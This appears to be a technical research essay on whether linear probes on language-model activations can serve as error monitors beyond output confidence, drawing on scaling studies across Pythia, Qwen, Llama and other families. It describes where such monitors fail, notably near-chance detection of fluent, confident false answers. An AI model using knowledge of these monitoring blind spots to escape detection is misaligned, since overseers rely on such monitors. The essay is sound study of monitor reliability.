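A small model's errors may also differ in kind from a frontier model's. *Detection Without Correction* reports an accuracy of 9.6 percent for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 43.8 percent for the one with 6.9 billion. A monitor that flagged every answer from the smaller model would be right about 90 percent of the time. Most of that model's errors probably come from missing knowledge, and an error probe's task is close to finding the few questions it can answer. A frontier model has learned the easy patterns that the small model lacks, so its remaining errors have other causes, and a probe that detects missing knowledge may miss them.

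Long tasks are the hardest to imitate with a small model. A frontier agent may work for hours, call hundreds of tools and fail because of an early decision. A model that predicts the next letter of a play does nothing comparable. Google DeepMind's team writes that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the combination of large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. Longer outputs also give a probe new shortcuts. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the length of the written reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predicted whether the final answer was right, so a probe could score well from these alone.

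### Replies, and the ladder of sizes

Researchers can partly answer the first objection by training a failure into a model, which produces a "model organism" with a known ground truth. Google DeepMind's team values these models for that reason but considers them, too, artificial and distant from frontier models. It seems safer to use the smallest model in which the failure arises naturally, even if that model has 30 billion parameters instead of 10 million. To answer the objection that a small model's errors may reflect ignorance, researchers can limit the test to questions the model normally gets right, as Simhi and colleagues did with their harmless preambles. Long agentic tasks have no comparable remedy, so researchers have to use a capable agent for those.

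A result can fail to carry over because of a flaw in the small experiment rather than its size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, used small models to decide which of two datasets was better for training. With a model of 125 million parameters, slightly raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) reversed the answer. When they trained the small model with a very low learning rate, its ranking of 23 datasets closely matched that of a carefully tuned model of a billion parameters (a rank correlation above 0.95). They studied training data, and a billion parameters is still small, but a monitor experiment could easily have the same problem.

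The most useful reply is to climb a ladder of sizes. The researcher runs the same experiment on several models of one family, fits a trend to the smaller ones, writes down a prediction for the next size, and only then measures it. Wu and Wei did this for probe error, which they define as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, it followed

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen2.5 and a probe that detects false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model cut the error by about 14 percent. The formula gives 0.059 for the model with 72 billion parameters, and the measured error was 0.056.

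Wu and Wei fitted their laws only to the smaller models of a family, then predicted the next model's error. Across six tasks and two types of probe, the predictions were within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a straight line through the last two models. The form of the law held in all five families they tested, but its constants varied. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another, so the law has to be fitted again to smaller models from each new family. Most of the models were base models, without post-training, although a smaller check on the post-trained Qwen2.5 models found the same downward trend in error.

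This is good evidence for ladders but weaker evidence for failure monitors. Wu and Wei's probes classify the text given to the model, for example whether a statement about a soldier's career is true. Larger models have learned more facts, so their activations unsurprisingly separate true statements from false ones better. An error monitor has to work where the model lacks the knowledge or skill it needs, and the same trend need not hold there.

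In Carmichael's measurements, adding a probe to output confidence gave almost no benefit in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, although it helped at 1 billion and 2.8 billion. Interpolating between those two sizes would have missed the drop. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models alone can never establish that a result is predictable across scale, and that researchers have to check it at the larger scale.

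For a frontier system, that check requires access that few people outside the developer have. As a partial remedy, Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose a law requiring developers to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, trained on the same data and with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. Analogs would remove much of the uncertainty about training recipes, but the frontier model would still be 20 to 200 times larger. In Wu and Wei's tests on Qwen2.5, each prediction was for a model only a little over twice the size of the largest model used in the fit.

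## Whether activations reveal more than output confidence

A probe can predict errors well and still add nothing to the output probabilities. Models make more errors when their output confidence is low, and because the output probabilities are a fixed function of the final activation, earlier layers likely encode an early version of the same uncertainty. If that uncertainty is the easiest predictive signal to find, a probe trained to predict errors will learn it. The probe will then duplicate output confidence and miss the same confident errors.

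A probe may have a higher AUROC than output entropy merely because it measures the same uncertainty with less noise. The useful quantity is therefore how much the probe improves predictions that already use output confidence.

### Removing confidence from a correlation

Partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities are related after a third has been accounted for. Let x be a probe's score on a token, y the loss, and z how unsure the output looks, for example one minus the highest probability. With r for the ordinary correlations between pairs,

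r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the probe and the loss correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with z. If z were their only connection, we would expect them to correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is 0.14 less than the actual correlation. Since z accounts for 36 percent of the variance of each quantity, the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64. The partial correlation is therefore 0.14 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation. If the probe and the loss had correlated at 0.36, the partial correlation would be zero.

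The same number comes from fitting one straight line to predict x from z and another to predict y from z, then correlating the residuals. This method also works with several controls at once. It removes only what a straight line can predict, so a curved relationship with confidence can remain.

### Carmichael's method

Carmichael built a measurement of this kind in April 2026 and applied it to open models of up to 32 billion parameters. It begins by working out how badly a model should do on each token, given how sure it looks. For every token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, Carmichael recorded the loss, the highest probability p_max and the length ‖h‖ of the activation vector. Least-squares regression then finds the best formula of the form

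predicted loss = a + b · p_max + c · ‖h‖

Each token is labelled 1 if its real loss is higher than the formula predicts and 0 if it is lower. In four models that Carmichael checked, b was close to −5. With b = −5, an illustrative value of a = 5, and length ignored, the predicted loss is 0.5 when the highest probability is 0.9, so a real loss of 3.0 gets the label 1. When the highest probability is 0.2, the predicted loss is 4.0, so the same real loss gets the label 0. The label therefore marks tokens on which the model did worse than its confidence suggested, whether or not the loss was high. About half of all tokens get each label.

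A linear probe then learns to predict this label from a middle-layer activation. To evaluate the probe on new text, Carmichael converts the probe's scores, the losses and the two controls into ranks, then computes the partial correlation between score and loss after removing the effect of both controls. Using ranks prevents a few very large losses from dominating the result.

The highest probability is a crude summary of an output with tens of thousands of probabilities, so the last step adds a stricter control. Carmichael trains a small neural network to predict the loss from the final-layer activation, which determines every output probability, and removes that network's prediction too. Any remaining correlation comes from information in the middle layer that this network could not extract from the final layer.

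| Removed from the correlation between probe score and loss | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Highest probability and activation length | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| These two and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |
| These two and the final-layer reader | 0.140 | 0.137 |

(The last Qwen figure comes from a separate set of runs, in which the second row was 0.255.)

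On GPT-2, the first two controls remove 44 percent of the raw correlation, the smallest loss among the 14 models for which Carmichael made this comparison. The average loss was 60.3 percent and the largest was 75.8 percent. Nearly all of the drop comes from controlling for the highest output probability, and very little from controlling for the length of the activation.

The average probably understates how much of a typical probe's signal is available from the output. With entropy as a third control, the share removed on Qwen rises from 63 to 84 percent. Entropy also removes more there than the final-layer reader does, even though entropy can be calculated exactly from the final activation and a good reader should have learned to use it. Making the reader eight times wider did not help. So some of the 0.137 that remains on Qwen after controlling for the reader is available from the output,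 and nobody has measured what would remain after controlling for both the reader and entropy. Carmichael acknowledges that stronger output monitors were outside the scope of the work.

In another test, Carmichael used four controls: the highest output probability, entropy, the activation's Mahalanobis distance from normal activations, and how common the token is. Together they accounted for about 67 percent of the raw signal. The remaining third may be the information a white-box monitor is supposed to provide, or it may be some simple property the controls missed.

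### Could the procedure create the signal?

Carmichael uses highest probability and activation length to construct the labels, then removes the same two quantities when scoring the probe, so the arithmetic might produce a positive number whatever the activations contain.

To test whether the arithmetic alone could produce the result, Carmichael trained ten probes on GPT-2 with the labels randomly reassigned to tokens. They scored 0.014 on average, compared with 0.292 for the real probe. Untrained probes with random weights also scored near zero on most models. If the arithmetic were enough, these probes should have scored well too. Fitting the regression on documents used nowhere else in the experiment changed the result by at most 0.017 across four models. The procedure also finds almost nothing in certain models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, although it builds their labels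 in the same way.

These checks answer the objection as stated. They are little help in judging whether the controls capture all of the model's confidence, because a shuffled probe would score zero either way. The evidence on that comes from the entropy row of the table and from a test that replaced the straight-line formula with a neural network. The network can represent any curved relationship between loss and the two original controls, yet the GPT-2 figure was 0.319, slightly higher than before. So a curved relationship between loss and the highest probability doesn't explain the leftover signal, but the shape of the rest of the distribution explains part of it.

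A probe that Carmichael trained for Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary web text scored −0.029 on such text, while the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on it. Carmichael takes the failure as evidence that the method does not create a signal where none exists. The failure also suggests that the labels become too noisy to learn from when the text is messy, which is a problem for operators whose users write less cleanly than Wikipedia.

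### How many more errors a monitor would catch

It is hard to tell from a correlation of 0.29 how many errors the probe catches, so Carmichael counted them. An error is any token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens are errors. The probe and output confidence each flag the 10 percent of tokens ranked most likely to be errors. The exclusive catch, which is the share of all errors that the probe flags and confidence does not, was 10.8 percent on GPT-2.

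Chance accounts for most of the 10.8 percent of errors that the probe catches and confidence misses. A detector that flags 10 percent of tokens at random will flag 10 percent of the errors, including some that confidence missed. Carmichael calculated that this random detector would have an exclusive catch of 8.1 percent, which implies that confidence alone catches about 19 percent of the errors, since 0.10 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.081. The probe's advantage over chance is therefore 2.7 percentage points. When the probe and confidence each flag 20 percent of tokens, the probe's exclusive catch is 14.9 percent, compared with 13.0 percent for a random detector, and the advantage shrinks to 1.9 points. Even on a Llama model in which the method finds almost no signal, the exclusive catch is 9.7 percent at the lower flag rate.

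Carmichael's main claim is that a probe trained on Wikipedia, with no further training, catches about one error in eight that confidence misses on question-answering tests. The tests covered reading comprehension, medical exams and common misconceptions, and were run on three post-trained models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters. At a 20 percent flag rate, only the probe caught between 10.9 and 13.4 percent of errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and test, and as low as 4.1 percent in the other two. Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for these tests. By the same reasoning as above, random flags would catch 0.20 × (1 − c), where c is the share of errors that confidence catches. Even the best result, 13.4 percent, beats chance only if c is above 0.33. It may well be that high, but the published figures do not show it. Confidence alone was also the more precise detector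 at every flag rate tested.

The probe does worst on fluent, confident, false answers, which are the errors operators would most like to catch. When Carmichael tested it on such answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for the three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides false answers into those that draw on real associations with the subject and those that do not. Standard detectors fail on the first kind, whose activations largely overlap with those of true answers, but easily detect the second, whose activations form separate clusters. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has probably recalled a real association between the city and the country, by the same process that would have produced a correct answer.

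*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model's activations must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model determines that itself, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. Consistent with this, using activations to classify correctness changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +3.0 percentage points compared with the best prompt-only baseline, which was within the noise. The argument doesn't rule out a correctness signal, and even without one, a probe can predict errors reasonably well by detecting the model's uncertainty about its answer, which is often a good guide to correctness.

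### Weak readings of the output

Comparisons between probes and outputs often use a poor reading of the output, which makes the probe look better than it is. For example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe did so with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures it had not been trained on.

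The knowledge that the model seems to have but not express is partly visible in its output scores. The difference between its raw scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. This difference was generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always above zero, so the model always chose YES. Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than that of the output scores in this model, and 0.008 higher in one with 8 billion parameters.

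Villuri and colleagues also built a task on which activations added information beyond the output scores. An ant walks a few steps on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated end position is correct. Each false position is the true end of some other walk, so the position alone doesn't show that it is false. On short walks, the probe reached about 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. On long walks, which the model could not follow, neither did much better than chance. In ordinary text generation, however, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes.

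Sometimes the output score is taken from the wrong place. One popular confidence measure is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a widely used software library reads this probability at a position where the model was about to write something else. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the resulting AUROC was 0.423 on one set of questions and 0.185 on another, which almost any probe would beat. Asking the question so that the model's reply falls at the scored position raised AUROC on the first set by an average of 0.129 across three Qwen3 models.

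A change of baseline also reversed the conclusion of *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). In the early version, the researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty multiple-choice questions. They then answered each new question by choosing the option whose activation extended furthest in the direction of that difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48 to 80 percent. They concluded that the model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output behaviour uses.

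The 48 percent came from cloze scoring. The prompt contains only the question, and each option's score is the probability the model gives its exact wording as a continuation. A model that can answer correctly may still give that wording a low probability, because the answer can be phrased in many other ways. The more common method is to include all the options in the prompt, each labeled with a letter, and compare the probabilities of the letters.

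The current version of the paper, now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, includes that comparison and covers 12 models instead of five. The direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and knowledge test, which supports the original measurement, but it loses to the best lettered baseline in all 36. The exception, outside those 36, is TruthfulQA, where the early version reported its largest gains, up to 52 percentage points. Its false options are popular misconceptions, which may differ in style from the true ones. A classifier that sees only the options, like the check that Villuri and colleagues ran on their ant positions, would show how much of the gain comes from that difference.

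A good baseline combines everything available without the activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* does this with five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, the answer's form, its text, the prompt, and confidence signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. A separate classifier scores each kind, and a final classifier combines the scores. Adding a score from the activations shows what they contribute. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC by 0.004 on recalling the codes of computer-security weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice security questions.

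Both gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The first is tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. With a similar Qwen model, knowing which code the model had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983, presumably because invented codes recur. When tested alone, the activations did very well on this task and better than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added more on the multiple-choice questions, so a probe's score by itself is a bad guide to how much it adds.

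A probe that reveals no more than output confidence can still be useful if it warns of failure earlier. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on misleading shortcuts. On 135 groups of problems, the probe scored 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy baseline, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. However, the probe gave its estimate before the model had written anything.

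### What the text already gives away

Besides tracking output confidence, a probe can work by recognising hard questions. In that case, a program that reads the text may do just as well, and it can run on a system whose activations only the developer can see.

The simplest control is for prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used linear regression to remove the part of each of the activation's 2,560 values that length could predict. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, still well above the 0.657 for length alone. More flexible models of length did no better.

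This rules out length as the explanation, but length is a weak alternative. The 444 programming tasks were divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, and the model, Qwen3-4B, solved 40 percent of them at the first attempt. A baseline that used only the tier might come much closer to the probe's performance. The study includes neither that baseline nor one based on output confidence. The omission matters because, in experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, activations tracked how hard a problem is for students more closely than they tracked the model's own success.

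*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used similar controls for factual questions. On three models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, probes separated questions the model knew from those it failed in all eight attempts, with AUROCs between 0.890 and 0.953. Question length reached at most 0.58 and subject popularity at most 0.60. The gap is large, but the test excludes questions a model gets right only some of the time, which are the hard cases for a monitor.

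A much tougher control uses another language model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations on the question, and trained others to predict it from the activations of a different model reading the same question. On standard tests, both kinds of probe did about equally well. The second model cannot contain private information about the first, so the probes must have relied largely on the question. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any private signal would then matter only on questions where models differ, and an average over a whole test would hide it.

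Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied a series of controls to one result from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Earlier versions of the work used a probe to predict whether the model would solve a logic puzzle, based on everything it wrote before its final-answer line. Kirin later found that 56 percent of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

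The current version uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and discards responses that already contain an answer. The probe reached 0.758, and the probabilities of the tokens the model had written reached 0.515. Kirin also gave the prompt and the same 48 tokens to text-only classifiers. One based on word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, reached 0.641. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, reached 0.770, matching the probe, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.552. Beating one text-only classifier is therefore weak evidence in a probe's favour, since another may do far better. DeBERTa's result was also fragile, falling to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last.

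Difficulty explained much of the rest. On 1,164 new puzzles, adding activations to the token probabilities improved the AUROC by 0.153. Kirin then gave the baseline six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, and the improvement fell to 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which no live monitor would know.)

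To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared pairs of responses to the same puzzle, one right and one wrong. The probe identified the right response in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so it had detected more than difficulty. The word-frequency classifier identified it in 75 percent. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was correct 76 percent of the time when the wrong response reached its answer first, and 52 percent otherwise. Both detectors seem to detect when a response is moving quickly towards a wrong answer, and the word-frequency classifier can do that without access to the activations.

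## Whether the signal survives in larger and more capable models

A probe that adds information beyond output confidence in one model may add none in a larger one. Carmichael ran the most thorough test of this, on 26 models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters. The test measured the correlation between probe score and loss that remains after controlling for the highest output probability and the activation's length. This confidence-controlled signal does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Some model families keep it at every size tested, while in others it is strong in one model and almost gone in the next.

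### Eight sizes of Pythia

Pythia gives the cleanest comparison because its developers trained all eight model sizes on the same text, with the same tokenizer, type of optimiser and form of schedule. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size to the size of the model and varied the architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads (the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens).

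| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Confidence-controlled signal | Also removing the final-layer reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from training text | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
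| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The signal ends at about 0.10 in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. Size alone cannot explain the gap, since the 1B model lies between the two weak sizes and keeps its signal. Poor language modelling cannot explain it either, since the 1.4B model predicts text better than the 1B model, with a final perplexity of 18.4 against 20.6, but its activations carry less information about its errors. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a value of 18.4 corresponds to choosing among 18.4 equally likely tokens.)

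Carmichael searched every layer of the 1.4B model and found no signal as strong as in the other models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the model's result on test text from 0.129 to 0.172, still well short of 0.21. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about zero, so the 1.4B model does have a weak signal.

To test whether the architecture is responsible, Carmichael compares all 28 ways of picking two of the eight sizes. The pair with 24 layers and 16 heads gives the largest gap between the picked and unpicked sizes, for a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. That p-value is correct only if this pair was singled out beforehand. A more neutral calculation starts from the two sizes with the lowest results, whichever they are, and gives the chance that two randomly chosen sizes have the same numbers of layers and heads. That chance is 2 in 28, or 7 percent, because the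 2.8B and 6.9B models also match each other. The run on deduplicated text strengthens the case somewhat, because it makes a one-off accident in training the 1.4B model less likely.

Even if the architecture is responsible, the effects of depth and head count cannot be separated in these models, because no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads. The architectural explanation could be tested with fairly little compute, using the ten training runs of the 410M model that Van der Wal and colleagues studied, which differ in their random seed. If all ten ended near 0.10, chance would be a poor explanation.

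### How the signal comes and goes during training

Pythia's developers also saved checkpoints, which are copies of each model at intermediate stages of training. Carmichael trained new probes on ten checkpoints of the 1B and 1.4B models, whose activations have the same length. Eight of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Training step | Tokens seen (billions) | Signal, 1B model | Signal, 1.4B model |
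|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 16,000 | 33.6 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 67.1 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 134.2 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 268.4 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The signal forms early in both models and weakens sharply by step 16,000. It then returns in the 1B model, but only briefly in the 1.4B model. Carmichael concludes that the larger model's architecture can carry the signal and that training erases it. If so, developers might be able to preserve it, perhaps by adding it to the training objective.

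The checkpoints also make the division between healthy and collapsed models look less firm. At step 64,000, the 1.4B model scored 0.214, which is higher than the 0.208 of the finished 2.8B model, which Carmichael counts as healthy. The 1B model would have counted as collapsed at step 16,000. A finished model's score is therefore one reading of a quantity that can change by 0.1 in the second half of training, and nobody has published the same curves for the other sizes. However, three runs ended within 0.006 of each other, which suggests more than random drift.

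The early signal may be different from the late one. At step 256, both models have a perplexity above 1,400 and make errors that a trained model would never make, so a probe that finds those errors may not have found a signal that could survive further training.

Further training can change how useful a probe is, even if the architecture stays the same and the model improves. Ordinary instruction tuning seems fairly harmless. It changed the signal by between −0.009 and +0.097 across five sizes of Qwen2.5, and hardly at all in Llama 3.2 1B.

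### Opposite lessons from Qwen and Llama

In Qwen2.5 the signal stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. In Llama it falls from 0.286 at 1 billion to 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion. Suppose a researcher had measured only one small model and assumed that larger ones would be similar:

| Small model | Signal | Natural prediction | Larger models in the family |
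|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | Moderate signal | 0.255 at 7B, 0.237 at 32B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | Good signal | 0.091 at 3B, 0.093 at 8B |
| Pythia 160M | 0.382 | Very good signal | 0.105 at 410M, 0.238 at 12B |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | Hardly any signal | 0.246 at 1B, 0.106 at 1.4B |

The researcher would have been right about Qwen and wrong about Llama, and nothing in the small models would have distinguished the two cases. The signal is stronger in the smallest Llama model than in the smallest Qwen model, but at 3 billion parameters Qwen has almost three times as much signal as Llama.

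Results from the smallest Qwen model could also have misled a researcher in the other direction. When Carmichael trained its probe on 150 to 450 labelled tokens for each number in the activation, the result was about 0.15, low enough to count as collapse. It rose to 0.215 with 600 tokens per number and 0.248 with 1,000. The low results varied little between repetitions, so narrow error bars would have made the mistake look like a solid finding.

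These comparisons between families are observational, since each company changed many things at once. Even within the Llama family, the 1B and 3B models differ in shape and in how Meta distilled them (trained them to imitate larger models), and the 8B model belongs to an earlier release. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, number of heads and activation length as Llama 3.1 8B, but its signal is 0.313, compared with 0.093 for Llama. The training recipe therefore seems to matter at least as much as architecture, although Carmichael's title says that architecture determines whether errors are observable.

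How much signal remains in a model family also depends on the controls. With entropy added as a third control, the signal in Qwen2.5 7B is 0.103, about the same as the 0.107 in Pythia 410M with two controls, where the signal has supposedly collapsed. Adding entropy lowers Pythia 410M to 0.035, so the ranking holds, but little signal remains in either model. Carmichael reports this stricter control for only three models.

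The differences between models also shrink when measured by errors caught. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 10 percent of tokens, the probe alone caught 11.4 percent of errors in Mistral 7B and 9.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, a gap of less than two percentage points despite a threefold difference in correlation.

Carmichael did all of this work alone, and nobody else seems to have repeated or disputed it. The largest model tested is Qwen2.5 32B, and Carmichael states that it is unknown whether the signal persists at frontier scale.

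Other kinds of probe work well on models in which this signal is nearly absent. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes were at least 80 percent accurate on every natural-language benchmark, for Llama 3.1 8B and for models from the Mistral and Qwen families. This is consistent with Carmichael, because those probes detect hallucinations rather than high loss on single tokens, and their accuracy includes whatever output confidence alone would have predicted.

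In the Qwen2.5 family, whether a probe improves with model size depends on what it has to detect. The error of Wu and Wei's probes for false statements falls as the models grow, but Carmichael's signal, which detects when a model's predictions are worse than they look, shows no such trend.

### Predicting whole answers up to 70 billion parameters

Operators mostly care about whole answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe to trivia questions and tested it on other kinds of question without refitting. The probe uses only the last token of the question, and all scores are AUROCs.

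| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
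| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |

The probe transfers well to questions about birth years and cities, which resemble trivia. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on embeddings of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers outperformed the probe on trivia for five of the six language models, but did worse on birth years and cities for all six. The activations therefore contain information about the model's own knowledge that can't be inferred as reliably from the question's text.

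The probe is close to chance on word problems, but it scores 0.78 to 0.86 on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Word problems need several steps, and there is little reason to expect a direction that separates known facts from unknown ones to predict whether those steps will go right. The researchers report decent results on every dataset when they trained and tested on the same one, so the activations carry some information about word problems, along a different direction.

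Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the signal as strongest and most consistent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but their table only partly supports this. The signal is stronger in that model than in Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, cities and medals, but weaker on birth years, arithmetic and word problems. The 70B model is also the only one of its size in the study and, unlike the 8B model, is instruction-tuned.

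Asking the larger Llama how confident it is also offers a simpler alternative to the probe. When the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, the 8B model's answers were useless on trivia (0.502). The 70B model's stated confidence scored 0.913 on arithmetic and 0.598 on word problems, better than the probe on both. Instruction tuning may explain much of this improvement, but a monitor for a large model has to outperform that model's own stated confidence, not the small model's.

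Individual cases suggest that the probe detects how familiar the model is with the subject. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" received the lowest scores. Mistral 7B gave the famous author A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was among the highest-scoring wrong answers. If larger models fail less often through plain ignorance, such near misses on familiar subjects could make up a larger share of their errors.

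### Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

A model can also become more capable by writing out more reasoning before it answers, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how this affects a probe that reads the prompt before reasoning begins. They trained new probes at each of GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning settings to predict whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct. They compared a linear probe, a neural network with 256 hidden units, and two classifiers, one using only the question's words and the other only its length.

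| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Question's words | Question's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe gets worse as accuracy rises. The neural network recovers most of the lost performance at the high setting, but not at the medium one.

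These AUROCs are uncertain because they are averages over three test sets, one of which, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30 questions. At the high setting the model solved 28 of them (93.3 percent), leaving two failures. If the average gives each set equal weight, moving one of those failures from the top of the probe's ranking to the bottom would change the average by about 0.17, more than the drop from 0.78 to 0.64.

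A larger test, on 2,975 school competition problems, also found that a linear probe predicted success less well when the model reasoned more. The rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.50 and then 0.40 at higher settings. On programming problems, where more reasoning raised the success rate only from 77 to 79 percent, the probe's AUROC hardly changed (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

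### Why the probe gets worse

Three explanations are plausible. The remaining failures may be less predictable, in which case no probe on the prompt can do much better. Success may depend on what happens during the reasoning, so the monitor would need to read activations later. Or the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe misses, and a different probe would help.

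Classifiers that see only the question also get worse. The text of a question is the same at every reasoning setting, so a change in the model's activations cannot affect them. The word-based classifier's lead over guessing roughly halves, from 0.18 to 0.08, as does the linear probe's, from 0.28 to 0.14. This is the best clue to the cause, and it suggests that the questions the model fails have changed, rather than how its activations represent them.

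An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy, with a 95 percent chance of success, and 20 are hard, with a 53 percent chance. Overall accuracy is 86.6 percent. A perfect forecaster, who knows every question's exact chance of success, ranks the hard questions as riskier and gets an AUROC of 0.79. The score is below 1 because some easy questions fail and some hard ones succeed. If longer reasoning raises the success rate on hard questions to 80 percent, accuracy rises to 92.0 percent, but the forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.66. It falls because the longer reasoning fixed the failures that were easiest to predict, not because the forecaster got worse. These figures are almost exactly those for GPT-OSS-20B.

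Labels also get noisier as failures get rarer. If one reference answer in a hundred is wrong and the model is marked down for it, such cases make up about 7 percent of apparent failures at 86.6 percent accuracy and 12.5 percent at 92.0 percent. Estimating success rates from five answers adds more noise, because a question with a true success rate of 0.9 gets five correct answers 59 percent of the time and then looks like a certain success. Having few failures also limits precision, and Kirin's result for the early reasoning of a looped model depends on only 45 wrong answers.

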